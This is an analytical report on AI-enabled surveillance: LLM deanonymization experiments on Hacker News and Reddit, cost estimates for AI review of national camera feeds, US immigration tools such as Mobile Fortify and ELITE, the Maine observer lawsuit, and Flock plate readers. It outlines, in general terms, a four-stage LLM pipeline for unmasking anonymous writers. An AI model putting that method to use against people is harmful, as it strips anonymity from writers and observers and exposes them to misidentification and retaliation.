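Ko and colleagues also gave a web-connected agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence. They had chosen the 40 histories from a very large set because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests, so ten in 40 is not a rate for ordinary users. In another test, which used 20 constructed cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16, although it had been asked to do a harmless analysis.

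Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, report the largest tests on ordinary writing in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They ran two experiments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the first, they used an LLM to summarise the writing of 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the rest.

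Recall is the share of findable people the system identifies, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. A system that guesses only when it is very sure will have high precision and low recall.

The second experiment started from the other end, with 987 known people on LinkedIn and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts among which to find theirs. The method has four stages, which the paper describes in general terms:

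1. **Extract.** An LLM reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could identify them, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, much as ForeSea does with video clips, and finds the accounts whose embeddings are closest.
3. **Reason.** An LLM compares the shortlist with the person in question, and picks the likeliest account or none.
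4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

With the threshold set for 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the people, compared with 4.4% for the embedding search without the reasoning stage and 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix algorithm. The paper also reports a separate analysis of how recall falls as the pool of accounts grows. That analysis gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, so the full method's recall is better described as a third to a half.

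The rise from 0.1% makes the change look bigger than it is for a determined investigator. The Netflix algorithm was poorly suited to this job because it compares lists of ratings, and the researchers had to give it lists of skills and employers. A skilled human would have found many of these people. Lermen and colleagues agree that the models use the same clues that person would, and they attribute the difference to cost.

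The researchers also say that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than those of people trying to hide. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a forum isn't trying to be anonymous, so they may mention an employer or a city more freely, and those details can remain after software removes the direct identifiers. The agent did worse on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, naming nine of them. The amount of writing also matters. When the team matched the accounts of people who discussed films in different parts of Reddit, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Such a system would have far more to work with in five years of posts about night shifts, a dog and a local football club than in a single post about a raid.

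### When most people have no match

In the main experiments, every person whom the system looked for was somewhere in the pool. A government searching for the author of a post often can't count on that, and the same threshold then produces a much larger share of wrong names. Lermen and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi)N}$$

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. When a true match exists, T is how often the system finds it and F is how often it picks the wrong person. N is how often the system names someone when no true match exists.

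Suppose T is 45%, F is 0.5% and N is 1%, and the system runs on 10,000 accounts. If all of them have a match, it makes 4,500 right guesses and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 100 have a match, it makes 45 right guesses and about 100 wrong ones, nearly all of them about people who were never in the file. Precision falls to 31%, even though T, F and N haven't changed. The three strangers who shared the nurse's surname and birth date lowered the match probability in the same way.

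An operator can raise the threshold to compensate. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. They tested it on 5,000 Reddit profiles with a match and 5,000 without, then recalculated for rarer matches. But to reach that precision, the method must give a wrong name to only about one in a million of the profiles without a match, and 5,000 profiles are far too few to measure a rate that low. A single wrong name among them would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. The 9% estimate therefore depends on the test having produced no such error at that threshold, and a bigger test might well produce some.

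Matching is more reliable when the official starts with a narrow question. If the writer of the post is certainly one of 2,000 hospital employees, a true match exists and the pool is small. An agency that runs the same software on every critical account in the country has neither advantage. But if the official is wrong about where the writer works, the best-scoring candidate in a narrow search is an innocent employee who happens to write about the same things.

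## What would it cost to watch everyone?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that watching the whole United States through its cameras would cost about $30 billion a year.

Patel assumes 100 million cameras and an AI model that looks at one frame from each of them every ten seconds. Models process text and pictures in small units called tokens, and companies charge by the million. Patel allows 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens, roughly what a fairly good open-source model costs. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames:

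$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}153{,}600 \approx 3.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ frames a year}$$

A 1,000-token frame costs $0.0001. The total is $31.5 billion, or $315 per camera and roughly $90 per US resident.

The number of cameras is uncertain. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a court brief that put the number at about 70 million in 2018, which would lower the cost to $22 billion. China has over 600 million, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), and the same calculation gives a cost of $189 billion there.

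In March 2025 Stanley estimated that analysing video with a model like Google's Gemini cost roughly 10 cents an hour. Running 100 million cameras all year produces 876 billion hours of video, which would cost about $88 billion to analyse at that price, nearly three times Patel's figure. Most of the gap comes from the number of tokens processed per hour of video. For its Gemini 2.0 models, Google counted one frame per second at 258 tokens each. That is ten times as many frames as Patel assumes, with about a quarter of the tokens in each. At Patel's token price, it comes to 9.3 cents an hour.

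Combining Patel's slower frame rate with Google's smaller frames gives a cost of only $8.1 billion. Stanley's article also cites the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that Gemini could analyse 68,000 personal photos for $1.68. At that price per picture, Patel's frames would cost $7.8 billion.

The cost can therefore vary tenfold with the same model, but the cheaper settings miss more. The nurse who crossed the square in forty seconds would appear in four frames at Patel's rate and forty at Google's. If one man takes two seconds to hand another a bag, sampling every ten seconds will miss the exchange four times out of five.

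### The bill at late-2026 prices

The table below applies newer prices to 100 million cameras. The Gemini prices are those listed in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* at the end of November 2026, except for the Gemini 4 Argon price, which took effect on 1 December. The two Gemma models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and their prices come from the comparison site LM Market Cap, which listed them in May. The totals are calculated as if every model used the same number of tokens per frame, which may not be true of the newer ones.

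| Model | Price per million input tokens | Patel's settings (1,000 tokens every ten seconds) | Google's settings (258 tokens every second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 | $13 billion | $33 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $32 billion | $81 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.12 | $38 billion | $98 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $95 billion | $244 billion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $1.26 trillion | $3.25 trillion |

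Patel's price still holds for a small model, but using one of Google's strongest models on every frame would cost forty times as much. Google charges half price for many jobs that can wait, a discount that would suit searches of old footage better than live alerts.

These figures cover only the model's input. Companies charge more for output, and a searchable record of a street requires some. If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote 100 tokens (about 75 words) for each of Patel's frames, the output would add $79 billion to the cost.

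Text is far cheaper to process than video. Suppose 300 million people each write 2,000 words a day in messages and posts, or about 3,000 tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read a year of one person's writing for 11 cents and everyone's for $33 million, about a thousandth of Patel's figure for cameras. That cost would hardly be an obstacle to a government that could get hold of the messages. Recorded speech costs just under three cents an hour to process on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at Google's usual rate of 25 tokens a second.

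### Does it get ten times cheaper every year?

Patel expects the cost of monitoring the cameras to fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, because a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. The essay suggests that by 2030 it might cost less to understand what is happening everywhere in the country than to remodel the White House. The venture capital firm a16z had described the same tenfold yearly fall in November 2024, but warned that it was very hard to predict whether it would continue.

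Early measurements suggested that a tenfold yearly fall in price was a low estimate. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But those figures used the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, so the price per answer may have fallen less.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by calculating the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on PhD-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The margins of error are wide, and the true rate for the science questions could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI (2026) also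 estimates a fall of "very roughly" five to ten times a year and acknowledges that its earlier figures were not ideal evidence.

A tenfold yearly fall in price is therefore at the high end of the better estimates, and it is probably too fast for the models that would watch camera footage. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their science scores, prices fell 31-fold a year in the most capable group but only 1.7-fold in the least capable. A model that describes street scenes for ten cents per million tokens is already among the cheapest, so its price has less room to fall. Epoch AI adds that models below some size may be too small for general work, however well developers train them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices in the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, or fall 1.9-fold a year, although the models in that class do not stay equally capable over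 time. None of these studies measured the price of understanding video.

Patel puts the cost at $31.5 billion in 2026, and different rates of decline from there produce very different bills. The middle row uses the 4.6-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models on the science questions.

| Yearly fall in price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
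| 4.6-fold | $6.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $70 million |
| 1.7-fold | $18.6 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

Patel's broader point holds even at the slowest rate, since a large government could find $3.8 billion a year if it wanted to. But the figures in the table apply only if the agency keeps using models with 2026 abilities. Google's list price for its Flash-Lite models has risen fourfold as the models have improved, from $0.075 for version 2.0 to $0.30 for version 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model was rising three- to eighteen-fold a year. If an agency upgrades whenever a better model comes out, its bill may never fall.

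A government could save money by running AI models on its own machines. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. The savings would probably be much smaller for open-weight models, because any company can offer them and competition keeps their prices close to cost.

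### What the same work costs in wages

Assigning one guard to every screen would take 438 million guards, each working 2,000 hours a year. That is more people than live in the United States. If each guard watched 20 screens, the country would still need 22 million of them. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, they would cost $876 billion a year, 28 times Patel's figure. Stanley points out that nobody wants to pay officers to watch places where almost nothing ever happens, but that objection is much weaker when AI can watch a screen for 3.6 cents an hour.

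Detective work has become cheaper too. Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent to identify the people behind Hacker News accounts, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. They say the same work could take a human investigator hours. If an investigator costs $50 an hour and needs four hours, one profile costs $200, or 50 to 200 times as much.

The agent's errors narrow that gap. Each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6, including the money spent on profiles the agent failed to identify. About one name in ten was wrong, so an agency that wanted to avoid acting on wrong names would have to check them all. If each check took half an hour, it would cost $25, several times what the agent cost per name.

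### What the sums leave out

Patel's $30 billion figure covers the cost of analyzing images with a model, but not of obtaining them. Many of the cameras belong to shops, landlords and households, and some aren't connected to anything outside the building. A government would have to buy, request or compel access, one owner or manufacturer at a time.

Transmitting and storing the video would add to the cost. If each camera sent one megabit a second, a modest rate, 100 million cameras would send 100 terabits a second. Thirty days of recordings would fill 32 million terabytes, and storing them would cost $3.9 billion a year, assuming a price of one cent per gigabyte per month. Sending only Patel's stills would take far less capacity, but investigators would have no continuous video to review. Running the model inside or near each camera avoids most of the transfer, but somebody has to buy and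 maintain the hardware.

Checking alerts could cost more than running the model. VESSI's most selective model raised false alerts on about 0.07% of frames. At that rate, a camera sampled every ten seconds would raise about six false alerts a day, and cameras across the country would raise 605 million, for a single question such as whether anybody is fighting. If a person dismissed each one in ten seconds, the work would need about 307,000 full-time staff and cost $12 billion a year at $20 an hour. With three questions, the checkers would cost more than Patel's whole estimate. A better model would raise fewer false alerts but cost more per frame.

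Officers then have to deal with the remaining alerts. If one in a thousand led to a visit, they would make some 600,000 visits a day. Patel writes that the shortage of people to watch every feed and read every message "goes away with AI", which is mostly right. But AI does not end the shortage of people to check results and knock on doors, except where a machine can impose the penalty itself. Schneier on Security describes future systems that would detect a broken rule and fine the person immediately, which would work for jaywalking but not for offences that require an arrest.

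### Cheap filters and short lists

No sensible agency would send every frame to a language model. Most cameras spend most of their time pointed at empty pavements, parked cars and closed doors. Simple software can discard those frames, a cheap model can look at what is left, and an expensive model can examine the few frames that still seem important. The yearly bill is then

$$C = N\,(c_0 + p_1 c_1 + p_1 p_2 c_2)$$

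where N is the number of frames and $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per frame of the simple software, the cheap model and the expensive one. The simple software passes on a share $p_1$ of the frames, and the cheap model passes on a share $p_2$ of those.

Suppose 5% of Patel's frames get past the simple software, and the cheap model passes 1% of those on to Gemini 4 Argon. The cheap model would cost $1.6 billion a year at $0.10 per million tokens, and Argon would cost $0.6 billion at $4.00. The total is $2.2 billion plus the cost of the simple software, which Stanley says most commercial cameras already include in some form. Sending every frame to Argon would cost $1.26 trillion a year.

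Lermen and colleagues saved money in the same way when they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. Checking every person against every account would have taken 88 million comparisons. Instead, an embedding search left 100 candidates per person, and a cheap model picked at most one of them. A stronger, more expensive model examined only that pair, so it made at most 987 comparisons.

Filters also discard some of the events that matter. If each of two successive filters keeps 80% of them, only 64% reach the expensive model, and it can't detect the rest. VESSI's most selective model missed about three-quarters of the frames with a visible crime, so using it as a filter would discard most of what the agency was paying to find.

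Choosing whom to watch saves even more than filtering, because it also reduces the costs that filters don't. An agency that picked 10,000 cameras around certain neighbourhoods, places of worship and bus stations would pay $3.2 million a year at Patel's prices, without any filters. At VESSI's false-alert rate, it would get about 60,000 alerts a day per question, and 31 people could check them. It would need agreements with far fewer camera owners, and it might have enough officers to act on what it found.

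Analyzing text gets cheaper in the same way. Suppose 5,000 accounts have announced that they will join the next protest against deportations. Running the agent on all of them would cost $5,000 to $20,000. A human investigator paid $50 an hour would cost $200 per profile at four hours each, so the same money would cover 25 to 100 accounts.

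## How do US immigration agencies use these tools?

US immigration agencies already save money by choosing whom to look for. Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carry out most immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, controls the borders. Both use AI to find the people they want and to identify others they encounter while searching. The records they search include those of many citizens.

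Outsiders learn about these tools partly from leaks, lawsuits and records requests, and partly from the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) own yearly inventory of its AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classed 35 of its law enforcement uses in 2025 as "high impact". The White House budget office reserves that label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

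### From a photo to a name

Suppose the nurse goes back to the square a week later and films agents arresting a man. One agent points a phone at her face. The phone runs Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE put into operation on 20 May 2025, according to the app's entry in DHS's inventory. Until then, CBP had used facial recognition mainly at airports and border crossings. A leaked email told ICE's deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an online record of changes in US immigration policy.

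The app sends the photo to CBP, where a service built for checking travellers compares it with stored pictures. CBP uses software from the Japanese company NEC, which turns the face into a "template", another name for an embedding. Biometric Update, a trade publication, lists passport photos, visa records and criminal justice databases among the sources of the stored faces. If the face search finds nothing, the agent can photograph the nurse's fingertips, and the system compares the prints with the government's largest store of biometric records. The app can also read the text on an identity card.

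The agent then sees possible matches, with names, birth dates and other details. User manuals seen by 404 Media, a technology news site, show that the app links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, and that ICE could add commercial databases later. According to the complaint in a Maine lawsuit, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the app can search about 200 million images. One person may have several of those images. A citizen who has never dealt with an immigration officer can be included because she once applied for a passport.

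The plaintiffs in Maine allege that DHS keeps the new photo for 15 years even if it matches nobody, and the department's own Privacy Threshold Analysis of the app confirms this. DHS staff fill in this form to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy assessment, and 404 Media obtained it through a freedom of information request. According to the Tracking Project's summary of the form, ICE gives people no opportunity to decline, and agents may collect the data "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". According to the Maine complaint, DHS also stores the location of each encounter alongside the photo. Even if a scan failed to identify the nurse, DHS would therefore still have a photo of her at a protest, with its location, that a later search could find.

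WIRED reported that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026. That is about 380 scans a day since the launch. Even if every scan was of a different person, ICE had scanned fewer than one in 3,000 US residents. Agents choose whom to scan, so the scans are closer to targeted surveillance than the database behind them is.

Local police can do some of the scanning too. CBP built a version called Mobile Identify for officers who do immigration work under "287(g)" agreements, named after a section of immigration law. It reportedly gives officers no details about the person, only an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, notes in a guide to Mobile Fortify that Google's app store no longer offers Mobile Identify. Biometric Update found another version, the ICE Task Force Module, which DHS launched in September 2025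 and could make available to more than 1,000 state and local agencies.

### A lead or an identity?

ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. The inventory entry refers only to "possible matches", and the known evidence supports this more modest wording. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about agents scanning a woman they had detained in a raid. The app returned two different names, both wrong.

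Such a result is unsurprising in a one-to-many search. Two photos of the same woman produce slightly different embeddings, so the closest stored face can belong to a different stranger each time, especially if the database has no picture of her. WIRED reported in a February 2026 headline that the app "can't actually verify who people are".

A possible match is still a useful lead, because an agent with a name can ask the woman for her birth date, look at her documents or check her fingerprints. But in the process the privacy form describes, agents search fingerprints after the face search fails, so a wrong face match can end the check before the agent collects what is usually better evidence. Even the right name doesn't settle whether someone may stay in the country, since a file can be out of date or incomplete.

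### Launch first, test later

DHS put the app into use before it had finished testing and reviewing it. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, the inventory listed "pre-deployment testing", the impact assessment, the independent review and an appeal process as still in progress. Staff were still developing the operator training and the monitoring. The field for potential impacts contained only a note that the assessment would identify them. ICE also reported that it had not tested or evaluated the matching models, because CBP owns them.

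A separate ICE tool that analyses number plates was in a similar state. Neither that tool nor Mobile Fortify had a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS approved the Mobile Fortify app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. The loss of central review matters more than the unfinished paperwork, because a central reviewer could have delayed the launch until someone had tested the app.

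DHS has also revised the inventory since publishing it. FedScoop found that CBP had lowered the rating of another identification tool, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, from high-impact to not high-impact. CBP gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously entered.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS wants a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies, for identity checks as well as investigations. Embeddings from one company's algorithm generally can't be compared with those from another's, so DHS would have to rebuild old records, convert them or write software to translate between systems.

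### A map of people to deport

Mobile Fortify identifies people whom agents have already met. ICE decides where to send agents using another tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), made by the American data-analysis company Palantir. 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, reports that the tool maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Officers can also sort people by criteria such as location and "Criminality", according to 404 Media's coverage of a lawsuit over the tool.

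The address scores use data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Fortune (2026) reported on the allegation that this includes data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Health records are useful for locating people because patients have a reason to keep their addresses current. A criminal record may give only someone's address at the time of an arrest, perhaps years ago.

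Generative AI helps with those older records. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the inventory entry for ELITE, describes a model that extracts addresses from warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions). Many of these documents are hard to read and follow no fixed layout, so an officer would otherwise have to find the address and type it in before matching software could use it.

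DHS presumed that this use was high-impact, then determined that it was not. That decision is easier to defend if the AI only copies addresses from documents. The ACLU argues that the entry appears to considerably understate the product's scope and power. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ordinary software may produce the map and the scores while the generative model only supplies some of the addresses. But an extracted address can lead agents to a particular home, and a mistake affects the people who live there whichever component made it.

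In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir $30 million to build a larger platform, ImmigrationOS, but less is public about it. Immigrant rights lawyers have sued for records about both systems, including the contracts, the training material and the data agreements between ICE, other agencies and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The agreements would show which tax, health and benefit records reach ICE, and on what conditions.

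ICE can also draw on commercial and police data. According to the Maine complaint, agents have had an app called Mobile Companion since November 2025 that lets them scan a number plate with a phone and see where cameras have previously recorded the car. The app also shows information from data brokers about the owner, such as addresses, associates, social media activity and voter registration. Agents can add a plate to a watchlist and get an alert when a camera next records the car. NDTV, an Indian news organisation, lists phone location databases and spyware among ICE's other purchases. The inventory includes a tool for analysing social media.

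ICE also gets leads from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes an LLM that summarises tips sent to ICE through the web, so that staff can identify the urgent ones sooner. ICE rated this use as not high-impact. Analysts still read the details of a tip, but a tip sent out of malice now also reaches them with a summary at the top.

Cushing (2026), writing for the blog Techdirt, discusses a 404 Media investigation of Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. This is plainly mass surveillance, and it goes further than ELITE because the units search the records of people in general for someone worth stopping, rather than starting with people whom ICE thinks it may be able to deport.

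### Why a doubtful address can be good enough

A confidence score can direct agents to a neighbourhood even when it would be a poor reason to visit any one home. Suppose the score is the probability that a target lives at an address, and an officer can choose between a house with one target and a score of 80%, or a street with ten targets at ten addresses, each with a score of 40%. On average, four of the ten addresses on the street would be correct.

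An officer can expect to find 0.8 targets at the house and four on the street. If the addresses are independent, the chance of finding no targets on the street is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, compared with 20% at the house. An officer who wants arrests should therefore choose the street, although six of the ten addresses there are probably wrong. If all ten addresses come from one old health file, however, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and the chance of finding no targets is much higher than 0.6%.

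Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* also describes ICE's preference for targeting neighbourhoods over confirming individual addresses, and raises the question of how this fits with the rules on warrants and probable cause. The map shows agents which streets are worth visiting. At wrong addresses and on the pavement, they meet people who were not on the map, and they can use Mobile Fortify and plate scanners to check quickly whether anyone there is a target.

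### What the agencies gain

The government has a reasonable case for much of this. Congress made it a crime or a civil violation to be in the country in various circumstances, and told these agencies to enforce the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets officers question, without a warrant, anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the United States. An officer who has lawfully stopped somebody has to find out who that person is. The inventory describes officers working with limited information and searching several unconnected systems. It lists speed and efficiency as the app's main benefits, and protecting victims as another.

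Speed can help the person who has been stopped. If a scan brings up the nurse's passport record, the agent has a reason to let her go within minutes, when he might otherwise hold her while someone checks her story. A correct match can also make an encounter safer by warning the agent that the person he has stopped is wanted for a violent crime. ELITE could direct agents towards people with convictions and outstanding warrants, if officers filter the map that way. Many critics of ICE would accept deporting someone with a final removal order and a record of assault.

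The strength of this case depends on how many minutes Mobile Fortify saves, how many wanted people it helps catch, and how many citizens are released after a scan. Its inventory entry gives none of these figures. When 404 Media asked about the app in October 2025, DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". DHS has since described the app in public, but its description doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the errors.

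### Minnesota, early 2026

In early 2026 DHS sent thousands of ICE and CBP agents to Minneapolis, Saint Paul and the rest of Minnesota for Operation Metro Surge. Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests and cost the community and the city government $700 million. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that face recognition was integral to the operation and helped extend it to citizens as well as immigrants. It cites a Human Rights Watch finding that people stayed home for weeks out of fear of the agents.

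The effect of the software is hard to separate from that of several thousand armed agents. The city's estimate covers all arrests, so it can't show how many followed a face scan or a lead from ELITE. People who hid at home were probably more afraid of violence than of a database. An ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, a protester, in January, and a Border Patrol officer killed Alex Pretti later that month.

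Federal agents have also approached people who were watching them and addressed them by name, according to the Tracking Project's summary of a March NPR report. By using an observer's name, an agent shows that he can find out who she is, but he makes no threat that she could quote in court.

Observers had already sued. In January Judge Kate Menendez barred federal officers from retaliating against peaceful protesters and observers (Truthout, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Stop Retaliating Against Minnesota Demonstrators*). A federal appeals court then suspended her injunction because it protected people in general, not only those who had sued. In September a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the ACLU of Minnesota over the use of force, including pepper spray, against protesters and observers (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). Because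 that lawsuit concerned force, it could not have settled whether DHS may scan and store observers' faces.

Illinois and Chicago brought their own case in January 2026 over immigration operations there, challenging face scanning among other practices. Just Futures Law includes the suit in its guide to Mobile Fortify. The state and city's account of how agents used the app is an allegation. Plaintiffs in Maine have been able to question agents under oath, so their case has produced more detail about what happens to an observer's data.

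### The observers in Maine

DHS began Operation Catch of the Day in Maine on 20 January 2026, announcing a list of 1,400 people to arrest. The next day Elinor Hilton filmed an arrest in a Home Depot car park in South Portland. Agents filmed her in return, one from about six inches away, and identified her car. One told her she would go on a "domestic terrorist watchlist" if she kept coming to such events, and that agents would visit her house that night. Two days later, other agents filmed Colleen Fagan and appeared to record her number plate while she was filming them. When she asked why, one answered that they had "a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

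Hilton and Fagan sued on 23 February, with lawyers from the non-profit Protect Democracy, among others. They asked to represent everyone in Maine whose data DHS collects because they peacefully observed or recorded its operations, and they want DHS to delete those records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem*.

*A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (Joffe-Block, 2026), an NPR report, described agents scanning Fagan's face. In court, videos confirmed the encounters, but the women's lawyers conceded that they did not know whether the agents had used government or personal phones, or whether they had run the pictures through Mobile Fortify.

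On 23 March the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine refused an emergency order. It concluded that agents had acted against formal DHS policy on both days and that some images were still on their phones, partly because the lawsuit required the agents to keep them. But it found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown that a database of observers existed, that it included them, or that the department had an unofficial policy of retaliation. The court contrasted their two detailed accounts with a Los Angeles case in which nearly 50 people had given evidence. It also found the requested order too vague, and hard to obey because agents would have to recognise the two women to avoid collecting data on them.

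The government denied that it had put either woman in any database. Its written evidence was that ICE and Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch, had searched their own databases. According to the complaint, though, Mobile Fortify photos go to the Automated Targeting System, which CBP runs, so those searches could have missed a photo stored there. The judge noticed that government lawyers had carefully avoided claiming that no database of observers existed.

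Two more observers, Carlyn Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, joined the case in April. Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that someone from DHS called to warn about a domestic terrorist watchlist, and that officers later detained Williams for extra screening when she returned from Canada. The plaintiffs then obtained documents and questioned agents. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, gives their interpretation of this evidence.

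| Question | The government's position in March | The plaintiffs' account in October |
|---|---|---|
| Were the threats real? | They were "empty threats" | The agent who phoned Williams also created an investigative record on her |
| Did agents try to record Hilton? | ICE had no record of her in its databases | An agent tried to create one and failed |
| Did the agents act on their own? | Yes, and against policy | When a team reported on observers, the command centre replied "Take em home" |
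| May agents lead observers to the observers' own homes? | DHS policy forbids targeting people for protected speech | The department's witness testified that agents may do this |
| Did anyone face discipline? | A supervisor was still reviewing one incident | No |

The right-hand column comes from one side's lawyers, and the court has not ruled on it. Parts of it quote the department's own messages and testimony, so they are harder to dismiss than the claims in the original complaint. The public version of the motion blacks out the category under which the agent filed Williams. The plaintiffs could question agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine, so the practice may have been more widespread than the evidence shows, or those two teams may have been unusually bad.

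If the account is right, the agents could carry out their threat without a special terrorist watchlist. The plaintiffs say that Williams's record is in ICE's case management system and in TECS, a database that border officers consult, and that it caused officers to detain both women at the border. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, also finds in the court records that data ICE enters about a person can feed CBP's screening. An officer at a crossing can therefore see a label that an agent in Portland entered months earlier, without knowing how little evidence supported it.

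DHS policy forbids records of how citizens exercise their right to free speech, except records relevant to authorised law enforcement activity. Before the operation, supervisors told agents to respect that right and to expect "agitators" and people who would impede them. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had described filming agents on operations as violence and a threat to their safety. Agents do face a risk if someone posts their names and addresses, and it can be proper to keep a record of a person who blocks an arrest. But an agent who regards filming itself as interference can apply the exception to almost any observer.

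The plaintiffs want the court to order DHS to archive Williams's records and to bar it from using against them any data collected because of their protected activity. They also want the court to forbid DHS from making watchlist threats and leading observers home. The case is now called *Hilton v. Mullin* because Markwayne Mullin has replaced Noem as secretary. The government has asked the court to dismiss it. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists the plaintiffs' final reply, dated 16 October, but no ruling on the plaintiffs' request or the government's.

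## How do police forces use them, and do they reduce crime?

Local police own many of the cameras that US immigration agents want to search. Towns installed them to solve car thefts, burglaries and shootings, and most councils approved only a few at a time.

### A dozen cameras, or 83,000

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases plate readers to police forces, housing associations and shops. The software records every passing vehicle's plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack, so an officer can search for a white pickup with a ladder even if no witness saw the plate. By default, Flock deletes this data after 30 days.

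Each police force decides who else may search its records. It can share them with chosen neighbours, with forces across its state or with a national pool, but to search the national pool it must open its own cameras to the other members. An officer enters a plate and a reason once, and Flock's software searches every network that shares with the officer's force and returns one list of sightings. Nobody in the other towns has to approve the search, although it appears in their logs.

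In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas had run such a search for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. The search covered more than 83,000 cameras in about 6,800 networks, an average of about a dozen each, and some were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that his office had opened a death investigation. A council that votes for a dozen cameras can give officers a thousand miles away a record of who drives on its streets, and may not realize it.

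ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but its agents also got search results by asking police officers who had access. 404 Media obtained logs that included more than 4,000 searches by local and state police, either on behalf of federal agencies or with a stated reason connected to immigration.

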